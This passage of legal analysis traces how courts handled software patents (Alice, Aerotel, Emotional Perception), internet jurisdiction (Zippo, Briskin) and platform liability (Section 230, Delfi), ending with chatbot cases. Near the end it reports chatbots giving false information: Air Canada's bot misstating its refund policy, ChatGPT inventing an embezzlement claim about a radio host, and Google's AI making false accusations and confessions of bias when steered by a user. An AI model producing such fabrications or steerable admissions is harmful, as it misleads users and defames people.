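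Courts used *Alice* to invalidate many patents. The patent lawyer Robert Sachs, who kept a tally called AliceStorm, found that in the first two years after the decision, federal courts ruled against roughly two-thirds of the patents whose eligibility they decided. That figure is a poor guide to the average software patent, since defendants mostly challenge the ones that look weak. Lemley and Zyontz examined five years of decisions in *Does Alice Target Patent Trolls?* (2021) and found that individual inventors and the companies they had started were the most likely to lose their patents. Many people had hoped *Alice* would be used against companies that buy patents only to sue on them.

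Outcomes can be predictable even when the rate of invalidation is high, so it takes separate evidence to show that decision-makers disagree. The best evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where thousands of examiners apply the same law. *Adjusting to Alice* (2020), by two of the office's economists, Toole and Pairolero, covers 33 areas of technology that *Alice* affected. In the 18 months after the decision, the chance that an examiner's first response would reject an application as ineligible rose by 31%. Uncertainty, measured by how much examiners differed from one another in those first responses, rose by 26%. The office issued more detailed guidance in January 2019, and over the following year the chance of such a rejection fell by 25% and the differences between examiners fell by 44%.

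This fits Kaplow's expectation that someone will turn a standard into firmer rules once it governs enough cases. But the rules came from the patent office, and the Federal Circuit has said that the office's guidance does not bind judges, so better agreement among examiners did not guarantee that a patent would survive in court.

Reinecke tested predictability more directly in *Is the Supreme Court's Patentable Subject Matter Test Overly Ambiguous?* (2019). He asked 231 patent attorneys to predict how courts had ruled on real software patents. They did better than chance but made many mistakes. He concluded that the Supreme Court's test was far from clear, though less ambiguous than its critics had said. The attorneys would probably have done better with ordinary clients' patents than with litigated ones.

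Judges were no closer to agreement. In 2020 the Federal Circuit split six to six over whether to rehear *American Axle v. Neapco*, in which a panel had held that a method of reducing vibration in car driveshafts was ineligible for a patent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022, although the government's lawyers had urged it to. Scalia thought vague tests were most dangerous where higher courts rarely stepped in, but judges still disagreed about American patent law even though it had a single national appeals court and the Supreme Court had reviewed it repeatedly. Regular review does little to settle a test if the reviewing court will not define its central term.

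The *Alice* test has produced a fairly firm rule on one question about AI patents. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), the Federal Circuit held that patents are ineligible if they do no more than apply generic machine learning to a new kind of data, without improving the models themselves. Recentive Analytics had patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which television programmes to broadcast in which cities. It pointed out that its models were trained repeatedly and updated as new data arrived, but the court replied that all machine learning works like that and upheld the dismissal of the case at the pleading stage.

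The court applied *Alice* and earlier decisions that moving a known technique into a new field does not make it eligible for a patent, rather than writing a new test for machine learning. A lawyer can now advise fairly confidently against patenting an ordinary model for a new business use. Cases are harder when the inventor says the model itself is better. Later in 2025 a review panel at the patent office withdrew an eligibility rejection of a method for training a model on new tasks without losing what it had learned from earlier ones. The panel said the rules on novelty, obviousness and adequate description were the proper tools for limiting patents.

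### Britain's four steps

English judges also wrote a test for software patents, and it lasted more than nineteen years. Briggs and Leggatt (2026), in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*, explain how it worked and why the UK Supreme Court abandoned it. British patent law implements the European Patent Convention. Article 52 of that treaty lists things that are not inventions, including mathematical methods and "programs for computers", but excludes them only "as such", a phrase lawyers have argued about for decades.

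In *Aerotel v Telco* (2006) the Court of Appeal, in a judgment by the same Robin Jacob, set out four steps:

1. Interpret the claim, the part of a patent application that defines what the patent would cover.
2. Identify what the inventor has actually contributed to human knowledge.
3. Ask whether that contribution falls solely within the excluded subject matter.
4. Check whether the contribution is technical in nature.

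The Court of Appeal thought the last step might be unnecessary but kept it because precedent required it. It refused to follow the European Patent Office's more generous approach, under which a claim involving any physical equipment, even pencil and paper, counts as an invention. That office removes the non-technical material later, when it considers whether the invention is obvious. The court called this "not intellectually honest".

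Emotional Perception AI wanted to patent a system that recommends music and other media. The system trains a neural network on pairs of tracks. For each pair, one number measures how differently people describe the two tracks, and the network calculates a second number for how much they differ in physical properties such as tempo and volume. Training adjusts the network until the second number is close to the first. The system can then suggest a track that should produce a similar feeling to another, even if nobody has described the suggested track.

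A hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office refused the application. A High Court judge allowed the company's appeal, and the Court of Appeal restored the refusal. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, all three had applied the four-step *Aerotel* test. One application is a small sample, but the conflicting results are some evidence that even experts have trouble applying the test consistently.

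The Supreme Court abandoned *Aerotel* for a different reason. In 2021 the European Patent Office's highest appeal body had approved the any-hardware approach. British courts do not have to follow that body, but they normally do unless convinced it is wrong, because a shared treaty should mean the same thing everywhere. Briggs and Leggatt also saw merit in the criticism that *Aerotel* mixed up two questions. Under the treaty, the question of whether something is an invention at all comes before the question of whether it adds anything new.

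The head of the British patent office, who defended *Aerotel*, argued that nobody had identified a case that would have come out differently under the European approach. The justices replied that those who wanted to depart from the treaty's accepted meaning had to justify doing so, because the treaty was the law. They added that if results stayed the same, switching to the European approach would do little harm beyond requiring some retraining.

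### Winning the appeal without getting the patent

Emotional Perception had also argued that a neural network is not a computer program, because nobody writes its instructions one by one. The High Court judge had agreed, but the Court of Appeal disagreed and defined a computer as any machine that processes information. The justices thought that definition too broad, since it would include a smoke detector and an old-fashioned jukebox. They held that a computer is a machine that performs computations, whatever technology it uses, and that a program is a set of instructions it can follow. A network's layers, connections, weights and mathematical functions are together instructions for processing data, so the whole network is a program. It made no difference that training had set the weights or that no human could have predicted them.

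This part of the judgment straightforwardly extends an old category, and it went against the company. The company won the appeal anyway, because its claims involved hardware, including a database and a user's device, and so did not cover a program "as such". The justices did not grant a patent, but sent the application back to the hearing officer to decide whether the invention was new and not obvious.

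Before making that decision, the hearing officer had to take an "intermediate step" that British courts had never used. The officer had to identify the technical character of the invention as a whole, then remove every feature that did not contribute to it. For example, a depth sensor for boats might have a formula that corrects its readings and a brass case chosen for its looks. The formula would stay because it helps the sensor measure depth, even though nobody can patent mathematics on its own. The case would be removed because, although it is a physical object, it does nothing technical.

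The justices declined to explain the intermediate step in much more detail or to apply it themselves, because nobody had argued the point before them. They also left open how useful twenty years of English decisions about technical effects would remain. In July, the UKIPO's notice *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026) instructed examiners to stop using *Aerotel* and to object to a claim as excluded subject matter only if it involves no technical means at all. That makes the opening stage very predictable and moves the difficult judgments to the intermediate step. According to Marks & Clerk's *Rewriting the rules*, it is unclear how examiners will identify technical character at that step, since the notice contains no examples specific to Britain.

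The early results support that concern. In a case about virtual dial gauges for boats, the hearing officer applied the intermediate step very differently from the examiner, according to Lewis Silkin's *Charting a new course* (2026). In May 2026 an examiner reported that Emotional Perception's claims lacked an inventive step, according to *Emotional Perception*, a note by the patent attorneys GJE. The hearing officer in its case then turned the company down again, according to World IP Review's *UKIPO’s veto of Emotional Perception patent is ‘not good for the economy’* (2026). He insisted that his reasoning followed the Supreme Court's judgment, while the company's counsel complained of "archaic thinking". Unless a further appeal succeeds, the company will have no patent, even though it got the leading British precedent on software patents overturned.

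### Why did Altai last?

*Altai* has lasted partly because no higher court replaced it. The US Supreme Court split evenly over Lotus's menus and later decided the Google case on another ground. In patent law, it stepped in twice in four years, while the UK Supreme Court abandoned *Aerotel* because of a treaty, without finding it unworkable. How long a test lasts is therefore weak evidence of its quality unless judges had a real opportunity to abandon it. *Alice* has already outlasted *State Street*, but few people would say it has made outcomes predictable.

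The content of the test probably mattered too. *Altai* divides a vague inquiry into smaller questions that an expert can investigate, such as whether the hardware required a particular file layout or whether other programmers routinely did the same thing. Under *Alice*, a judge must decide whether something is abstract, often at the pleading stage and without expert testimony.

*Altai*'s filters also adjust as technology changes. A feature that was an original choice in 1992 may be standard practice now, and courts can filter it out without changing the test. *Whelan* depended on one view of how programmers work, and the machine-or-transformation test suited factories better than software. Those two tests support Easterbrook's warning about law made for particular machines. *Altai* is an exception, perhaps because so little of it was about computers.

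Its flexibility makes it harder for companies to know in advance what they may copy, as a long dispute between two software companies shows. World Programming sold a product that could run programs written in the language of SAS Institute, a maker of statistical software. In 2012 the European Court of Justice ruled that copyright in a computer program does not cover its functions, its programming language or the format of its data files, though it left open whether other copyright rules might protect a language or a format. In the United States, SAS lost its copyright claim in 2023, when the Federal Circuit agreed with a Texas judge that SAS had not shown what remained protected after filtration. World Programming won on the main points in both places. A company planning a similar product in Europe could learn most of what it may copy from the ruling, but in the United States it would first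 have to pay an expert to apply the filters to its competitor's program.

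## What became of the test courts wrote for websites?

Before a court can decide a case, it must have power over the defendant, which lawyers call personal jurisdiction. The question often comes up in the United States because people in one state want to sue a company in another. If the court lacks jurisdiction, it dismisses or transfers the case, and the plaintiff has to pursue it somewhere else, usually nearer the company. Websites made the question harder in the 1990s because anyone could open the same page from any state. A trial judge in Pennsylvania wrote a test for websites in 1997. Other courts quickly adopted it, but it slowly fell out of favour.

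### The older test

A company has to answer any claim in the states where it is "at home", normally the state that chartered it and the state of its headquarters. Elsewhere, the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits a court's reach. Since *International Shoe v. Washington* (1945), the Supreme Court has required a defendant from outside the state to have "minimum contacts" with it. Courts usually divide the test into three steps:

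1. The defendant must have deliberately made contact with the state, for example by selling things there.
2. The plaintiff's claim must arise out of those contacts or relate to them.
3. It must be reasonable to hear the case there.

Two Supreme Court cases from the 1980s illustrate the first step. In the first, a couple bought a car in New York and had an accident while driving through Oklahoma. Oklahoma's courts could not hear their claim against the New York dealer, because the dealer's only connection with Oklahoma was the buyers' journey. In the second, *Hustler*, an Ohio magazine, had to defend a libel case in New Hampshire because it regularly chose to sell copies there, even though they made up less than one percent of its sales.

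### A scale for websites

The maker of Zippo lighters, a Pennsylvania company, sued a California news service that used the address zippo.com. The service had no office or staff in Pennsylvania, but about 3,000 of its 140,000 paying subscribers lived there, and it had contracts with seven internet access providers in the state. The service argued that it had merely put up a website that some Pennsylvanians happened to find.

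In *Zippo Mfg. Co. v. Zippo Dot Com, Inc.* (1997), Judge McLaughlin of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania ranked websites on a sliding scale. At one end, a company makes contracts with people in another state and knowingly and repeatedly sends them files, which is enough for jurisdiction. At the other end, a "passive" site only displays information, which is not enough. For interactive sites in between, which exchange information with the user, a judge looks at how interactive the site is and how commercial the exchange is.

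McLaughlin did not need the middle of the scale to rule for the lighter company. He wrote that this was "not even an interactivity case", because the news service had sold subscriptions to Pennsylvanians and could have refused to sell them. That reasoning comes from the older test, and he said the scale was consistent with that test. The most influential part of the opinion therefore dealt with cases that were not before him.

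Courts had good reason to want the advice, because the few decisions about websites conflicted. In 1996 a judge in Connecticut held that a Massachusetts company could be sued there because it had a website and a toll-free number. The same year a judge in New York refused to hear a case against a Missouri jazz club whose site listed its shows and told people where to get tickets. The scale let judges sort such cases by looking at the site. No other court had to follow a Pennsylvania trial judge, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, quoted the scale in 1997, and the Fifth and Tenth Circuits relied on it in 1999.

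### Adding intent

The Fourth Circuit's *ALS Scan, Inc. v. Digital Service Consultants, Inc.* (2002) exposed a gap in the scale. A Maryland company found its copyrighted photographs on someone else's website and sued, among others, the Georgia business that supplied the site's internet connection. The judges worried that if sending a signal into a state were enough to be sued there, anyone who put anything online could be sued in every state, and state boundaries would no longer limit courts.

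They said they were "adopting and adapting" *Zippo*, but they changed it considerably, and interactivity is not one of their three requirements. The defendant must direct electronic activity into the state, the defendant must show an intent to do business or otherwise interact there, and the activity must give someone in the state a possible legal claim. The Georgia business had not aimed any activity at Maryland, so the claim against it failed.

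Later that year the same court applied *ALS Scan* in a case against two Connecticut newspapers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2002). A Virginia prison warden said the newspapers had defamed him in online articles about Connecticut prisoners held in Virginia. The court found no jurisdiction, even though the newspapers knew he lived in Virginia and people there could read the articles.

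### Why the scale stopped working

In 1997 interactivity was a fair clue to whether a company was doing business with people far away. A jazz club's site only advertised the club, while a site that took credit cards belonged to someone who wanted distant customers. Today the same club would probably sell tickets online, collect email addresses and put cookies, small tracking files, on visitors' devices. Once nearly every site did such things, nearly every case fell in the middle of the scale, where judges applying *Zippo* had to examine the "level" of interactivity, but the opinion did not specify how much was enough.

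The scale also had a flaw unrelated to technical change. Jurisdiction depends on the defendant's connection with a particular state. The scale instead measured a website's interactivity, which is usually the same in Vermont as in California, so judges had to infer the connection.

In the Seventh Circuit's *State of Illinois v. Hemi Group LLC* (2010), for example, Illinois sued a company that sold discount cigarettes from New Mexico through several websites, alleging that it broke state and federal rules on such sales. The only specific Illinois sales in the complaint were to a state revenue agent, who had bought more than 300 packs. Hemi shipped to every state except New York, where it had been in litigation. Its sites were interactive for New Yorkers too, but it had chosen not to sell to them. The court thought this showed that Hemi knew sales could expose it to lawsuits and knew how to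 avoid them.

The court ruled for Illinois without using the scale, and the judges said they had omitted it on purpose. They called it "short-hand" for the ordinary test, and they did not think the ordinary test was so hard to apply to the internet that it needed a substitute. They also warned against finding jurisdiction just because people in a state can reach a site, even if the site is interactive. McGrath (2011), a Chicago lawyer, described the court as moving from interactivity to "targeting".

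### Can a company target everyone?

Targeting is also hard to apply as a test, because a company that serves the whole country in the same way may seem to target no state in particular. The Ninth Circuit accepted a version of that argument in 2020, when it held that American courts could not hear a case against the Polish operator of a pornography site because the site had no special focus on the United States. The court reached this result even though nearly a fifth of the site's traffic came from the United States and the site adjusted its advertisements to the viewer's location.

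Five years later, the Ninth Circuit changed course in *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025). Briskin, a Californian, had used his phone to buy clothes from a California shop. According to his complaint, the payment form seemed to belong to the shop but came from Shopify, a Canadian company that runs online sales for merchants. He alleged that Shopify put tracking cookies on his phone and used the data to build a profile that it sold. A trial judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and three appeals judges agreed. A panel of eleven judges then reversed, with one dissent.

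Both sides and the court agreed that the internet needed no jurisdictional standard of its own. The majority compared the case to one in which someone tricks their way into a Californian's home and copies personal files, which California's courts could obviously hear. Shopify conceded that it could tell the phone was in California. The majority also overruled the requirement that a company treat one state differently from others, because a business aiming at all fifty states could otherwise escape specific jurisdiction in all of them.

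The majority kept some of the old vocabulary. It still requires "something more" than a passive website, and it repeated an earlier list of factors that includes interactivity. Judge Collins, who agreed with the result, wanted to drop the distinction between passive and interactive sites. He saw no reason to exempt websites from a rule that already applies to national magazines.

Judge Callahan, dissenting, imagined Briskin looking at an item in California, paying for it in Nevada and then browsing in Oregon. Under what she called the "traveling cookie" rule, all three states could probably hear a case against Shopify because Briskin happened to drive there. The majority answered that Shopify allegedly knew where the phone was when it acted. That addresses the claim that Shopify's contact with California was accidental, but not Callahan's complaint that the customer's movements determine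 which states can hear a case.

### Where the courts stand

The Supreme Court has never said how online contacts should count, and it expressly left the question open in 2014 and 2021. It had another chance when Vermont sued Meta, claiming that the company had designed Instagram to be addictive to teenagers. Vermont's highest court let the case proceed, and Bloomberg Law's *Meta Hits Setback as Vermont Court Says Addiction Case Can Go On* (2025) quotes the court's finding that Meta had purposefully entered the state's social-media and advertising market.

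Meta's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to review the case, argued that courts were divided. According to Meta, the Fourth and Ninth Circuits and the top courts of Vermont, Iowa and Nevada look at a company's whole business model, while three other circuits look only at the conduct behind the lawsuit. Meta had an interest in making the disagreement look large, but the Vermont trial judge had also found no clear test. Fortune (2026) reported that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2026, in a brief order that gave no reasons. The denial left Vermont's ruling in place without endorsing it.

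| Federal courts | Approach to websites |
|---|---|
| Fourth Circuit | *Zippo* as adapted in *ALS Scan*, with intent to do business in the state as the main question |
| Sixth Circuit | Trial judges still place sites on the scale, but look for actual sales to people in the state |
| Seventh Circuit | The ordinary test, without the scale |
| Ninth Circuit | The ordinary test, with interactivity as one factor and no need to single out a state |
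| Third, Fifth and Tenth Circuits | According to Meta, whether the company aimed the disputed conduct at the state, with little weight on how it makes money there |

### An AI company with customers in every state

Suppose a company in Colorado runs a chatbot on a public website. The company has a million paying subscribers, 5,000 of them in Maine, and many more people use a free version. It has no office or staff in Maine. Three Maine residents want to sue it in their own state.

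| Plaintiff | On the *Zippo* scale | Under the older test |
|---|---|---|
| A subscriber who says the company sold her private conversations | Jurisdiction, because the company has contracts with Maine customers and keeps sending them data | Jurisdiction, because the company chose to sell to people in Maine and her claim comes from that sale |
| A user of the free version with the same complaint | Unclear, because the site is in the middle | Probably jurisdiction under *Briskin* if the company knew where he was and profited from his data, but less certain in other circuits |
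| A novelist, not a customer, who says the company trained its model on her books | The same end of the scale as for the subscriber, because the company's business in Maine is the same | Doubtful, because the training took place elsewhere and may have too little to do with the Maine subscriptions |

The *Zippo* scale covers only the first of the three steps, so a judge using it would still have to ask whether the novelist's claim related to the company's business in Maine. The scale adds nothing in the subscriber's case and gives no answer in the free user's. The older test doesn't give a certain answer for the free user either, but lawyers can at least use it to work out which facts to look for.

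In a real case that went much the same way, eight music publishers sued the AI company Anthropic in Tennessee, alleging that it had trained its chatbot, Claude, on their song lyrics. In *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, decided in June 2024, the judge used the *Zippo* scale and put Claude's website in the middle. Users could hold sophisticated conversations with Claude, but the publishers had no evidence that anyone in Tennessee had bought anything through the site. Anthropic also had three business customers in the state and three employees who worked there from home, but the judge found no sign that it had sought them out because they were in Tennessee, and the case moved to California.

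The lack of proven sales mattered far more than where the site fell on the scale. Proof of several thousand Tennessee subscribers would have given the publishers a much stronger argument on the first step, but they would still have had to connect those subscriptions to their copyright claims.

Physical presence can make jurisdiction much easier to decide. When Dow Jones sued the AI search company Perplexity in New York, the judge noted that the company rented an office and employed people there, according to Loeb & Loeb (2025). The judge also mentioned its "highly interactive website", so *Zippo*'s vocabulary is still in use even when a company has a local office.

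### Was the older test more predictable?

*Zippo* fits the prediction of Easterbrook and Dickinson that tests written for one technology go out of date and courts return to general law. It seems to have aged badly because it relied on a technical feature that stopped being unusual. *Altai* has lasted better because it lets judges filter out whatever has become standard practice. If a court wants a durable test for AI and the issue is who chose to do what, and where, it would do well to ask that directly instead of asking whether a system is "generative" or "autonomous".

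The return to general law has not made results easy to predict, however. In *Briskin*, the trial judge and the first three appeals judges all applied the older test as their circuit then understood it, and a larger panel of the same court reversed them. Eric Goldman, a law professor, complains in *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?* that the decision leaves it unclear how Shopify could avoid California's courts. He teaches the subject with a slide about Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. *Zippo* was a poor test, but neither approach can fix part of the problem, which is that state borders matter less to an online business than to a car dealer.

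These cases are weak evidence about safety because jurisdiction determines where a company must defend itself, not how carefully it must behave. After the Ninth Circuit sent Briskin's case back, the trial court found that Shopify had not violated California law, according to Goldman. A company can also respond to a jurisdictional ruling without improving anything. Hemi, for example, stopped selling cigarettes to New Yorkers but kept shipping them to the other forty-nine states.

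## Is a company answerable for words that appear on its service?

A court with jurisdiction over an online company may have to decide whether the company is responsible for what people read on its service. The main doctrine for false statements about people is defamation. Long before computers, defamation law had separate categories for businesses that spread other people's words.

A publisher, such as a newspaper, chooses and edits what it prints, so the law holds it responsible for a libel much as if it had written it. A distributor, such as a bookshop or a library, is responsible only if it knew or had reason to know of the libel. These categories suited the print trade because whoever controlled the text usually knew what it said. Editors normally read each article before printing it, which a bookseller can't do for every book in stock.

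American constitutional law also requires some fault. A private person must usually show that the defendant was at least negligent. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

### A library and a newspaper

CompuServe, an early online service, offered its customers a forum for journalists. An outside company ran the forum, and another wrote a daily newsletter for it, *Rumorville*. The makers of a competing newsletter sued CompuServe because *Rumorville* had, among other things, called their business a "start-up scam". In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal trial judge in New York compared the service to an electronic library and granted CompuServe summary judgment. CompuServe had no chance to read the newsletter before it went online, and nothing suggested that it knew or should have known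 about the statements.

Its competitor Prodigy advertised itself as a family service and had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words, and "board leaders" who could delete messages. Users were posting about 60,000 messages a day, far more than Prodigy's staff could read. In 1994 an anonymous user wrote on its financial bulletin board that Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, had committed fraud in a share offering. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state trial judge held that Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen to control what appeared on its boards.

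Each ruling applied the old categories reasonably, and the two are consistent, but together they gave online services bad incentives. A service that never looked at its users' messages was treated like a library, while one that deleted some of the worst became responsible for those it missed. The judge in Prodigy's case knew of this worry and replied that the market might reward a service for the extra control.

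The rulings illustrate Lessig's point about old rules that depend on an unstated fact, in this case that a company that edits messages knows what they say. This was no longer true of Prodigy, whose software could screen thousands of messages that nobody had read.

Courts might have fixed the problem themselves. In 1999, after Congress had already acted, New York's highest court ruled for Prodigy in a case about abusive messages that an impostor had sent in a teenager's name. The court relied on ordinary defamation law and said that the power to exclude some vulgar messages did not make Prodigy the publisher of millions of others.

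### Congress removes the penalty

Congress passed Section 230 in February 1996, nine months after the Prodigy ruling, and the committee report said that one purpose was to overrule it. The statute bars anyone from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. A newspaper can still be liable for a reader's letter that it prints, but not for the same words if the reader posts them in the comments on its website.

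The statute does not mention distributors, and Kenneth Zeran's lawyers tried to rely on that omission. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts that joked about the attack, with Zeran's first name and telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the advertisements, but he received abusive calls, at one point about every two minutes. AOL took down the first advertisement after he complained, but more appeared. Zeran argued that AOL was at least a distributor and had to act once it knew about the advertisements.

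The Fourth Circuit ruled against Zeran on the pleadings in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). It held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so Section 230's protection for publishers covers distributors too. The judges reasoned that if every complaint could make a service liable, the service would have to investigate each one quickly or delete the message, and deleting would be easier. A service might also stop looking for bad material, because knowing about it could make the service liable.

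Courts have generally followed *Zeran* for almost thirty years, though Justice Clarence Thomas argued in 2020 that they had read the statute too broadly. The rule from the case has been one of the most predictable in internet law. But the decision was hard on Zeran himself, because nobody ever identified the person who posted the advertisements.

### When does a host become an author?

Section 230 protects a company only against claims over information from "another" provider. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, notes that the statute defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A website can therefore host some words on a page and legally be an author of others.

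Roommates.com, which matched people looking to share a home, both hosted users' content and helped create it. It made users choose from menus to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. Housing groups argued that this broke anti-discrimination laws. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a service loses its Section 230 protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The menus met that test because the company had written the questions and required answers. Some users also wrote discriminatory things in a blank box for additional comments, but the company kept its protection for those because the box's prompt was generic.

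The company still won the case in 2012, when the same court held that the housing laws did not cover the choice of a roommate. If a company loses the protection of Section 230, the plaintiff can go on to argue the ordinary claim, but the company is liable only if that claim succeeds.

The material-contribution test is easy to apply to a blank box, but courts have disagreed about software that chooses what people see, as Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) describes. In 2019 the Second Circuit held that Section 230 protected Facebook's algorithms for suggesting content, even when they suggested posts by Hamas, and the Ninth Circuit ruled similarly on another site's recommendations. In 2024 the Third Circuit held that the statute did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. Other plaintiffs avoid the question by suing over a product's design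 instead of anyone's words.

### Europe's list of factors

The European Court of Human Rights drew up a list of factors for cases about readers' comments. It decides whether a national court's ruling violated a right such as freedom of expression, not the defamation claim itself, and it gives national judges some leeway.

Delfi, a large Estonian news site, published an article in 2006 about a ferry company that had damaged planned ice roads. Readers left 185 comments, and about 20 of them threatened or abused a leading figure in the company. Delfi had a word filter and a button for reporting comments. It removed the abusive ones on the day his lawyers complained, about six weeks after they appeared. Estonia's courts held it liable and awarded him about €320. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European court accepted that result by fifteen votes to two, after considering four factors:

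- the context, including the fact that Delfi was a commercial site that invited comments
- the steps Delfi took to prevent or remove unlawful comments
- whether the victim could realistically have sued the commenters instead
- the consequences of the ruling for Delfi

The result was different eight months later in *MTE v. Hungary* (2016). A news site and an association of internet companies had published criticism of how a property company billed its customers, and readers had added vulgar insults in the comments. The property company sued without first asking for the comments to be removed, and Hungary's courts held both publishers liable. The European judges applied the *Delfi* factors, also considered the property company's conduct, and unanimously found a violation of freedom of expression.

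Both cases involved websites that let people report comments. The main difference was that the Estonian comments included hate speech and threats, while the Hungarian ones were merely rude. Later decisions mostly fit that distinction. The court accepted Swedish and Norwegian rulings that websites were not liable for insults. In 2023 it upheld France's conviction of a politician who had not deleted hateful comments about Muslims that other people had posted on his Facebook page.

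A lawyer can therefore read the list almost as a rule that a large site should find and remove threats and hate speech without waiting for a complaint, and should respond to complaints about everything else. Kaplow's model predicts this process, and the record is better than Scalia's criticism of balancing would suggest. It is still unclear when an insult becomes hate speech, though, and the court's record looks more consistent than it is because the court defers to national judges.

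The Estonian litigation may also have changed Delfi's behaviour. After losing in Estonia's supreme court in 2009, the company set up a team of moderators to review comments.

### The airline's chatbot

A chatbot is hard to fit into these categories because it composes sentences that no user wrote and no employee has read. The first well-known ruling on a chatbot's statements came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and it did not involve defamation.

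Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused him a refund, and Moffatt brought a claim for negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him inaccurate information, and that he lost money by reasonably relying on it.

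In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" because the airline seemed to be saying that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The member held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

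The tribunal's ruling was a final decision on the evidence, but it does not bind other courts. Air Canada had also told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. A company with good testing records might have had a stronger defence, since the claim depended on showing carelessness.

### The radio host and ChatGPT

The first U.S. defamation case about a chatbot to reach judgment came from Georgia. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who wrote about guns, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025), he first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it only a link, and ChatGPT replied that it could not open it. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary that falsely said the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from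 the group. Riehl worked out within an hour and a half that this was wrong.

Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The trial judge refused to dismiss the case at the pleading stage and gave no reasons, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. After the two sides had exchanged evidence, she ruled for OpenAI at summary judgment in May 2025, on three separate grounds:

1. Meaning: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because he had seen general warnings about errors and specific ones about the link.
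2. Fault: Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that it led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not rebut this. As a public figure he needed to prove actual malice, which is harder still.
3. Damages: Walters admitted that the summary had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Walters also argued that releasing a chatbot known to invent facts was negligent in itself. The judge answered that accepting this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, no matter how careful the company had been.

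Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, thinks a similar claim would also be hard to win in England. A claimant there must show serious harm to reputation, which is difficult when the only reader did not believe the statement. She doubts that warnings will matter as much once people routinely trust what chatbots tell them.

### Starbuck's letters to Google

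Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had more support for his claim than Walters because he had complained before the statements he sued over appeared. He posted on X in December 2023 that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, was producing falsehoods about him. A Google employee contacted him, but later wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. In July and August 2025 he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department. He then sued over 22 statements from the following two months, including false claims that he had sexually assaulted women, had a criminal record and took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

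Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google*, arguing that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements, that Google's warnings ruled out malice, and that he had not shown any harm. Adams (2026) rejected all three arguments on July 24, applying established defamation law and Delaware's lenient pleading standard, which requires only that success be possible. She did not find that Google defamed anyone, and Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI's output can be defamatory.

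Some of Starbuck's evidence came from Google's own AI. He said it had generated statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google pointed out that Starbuck was relying on these statements while calling the AI a habitual source of falsehoods. Adams replied that she could not assume in Google's favour that the statements were false, although she called the theory "sensational".

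A chatbot's admission is poor evidence because the chatbot does not normally have access to usage records or to its developers' motives, and a user can often steer it into agreeing with an accusation. The letters are much stronger evidence if they identified the false statements and reached someone able to act. Actual malice has to exist in the mind of a person responsible for the publication, and Google argued that its lawyers were not responsible for it. Adams left that question for later, noting that running an AI system is a team effort.

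The three cases conflict less than they appear to. Air Canada was describing its own refund policy to a customer who believed it, while Riehl had good reason to doubt ChatGPT's summary of a document because it had already responded that it could not open the document. Adams distinguished *Walters* because the Georgia judge had evidence about the warnings and Starbuck had alleged that he gave Google notice. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement. The two American cases had the same outcome at the pleading stage.

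### Does Section 230 cover a model's own words?

No court appears to have held that Section 230 protects a chatbot's own answer. The *Walters* decision rested on defamation law, and the *Starbuck* decision does not mention the statute. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described Section 230's application to generative AI as a question of first impression.

The closest American ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertisements. Investors alleged that scammers had used Facebook and Instagram to sell them worthless Chinese shares, and that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had written some of the false text. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that a federal trial judge in California refused in March to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had supplied the idea, but the language was "still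 the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because those plaintiffs had complained only that Meta's algorithms amplified the scammers' own advertisements.

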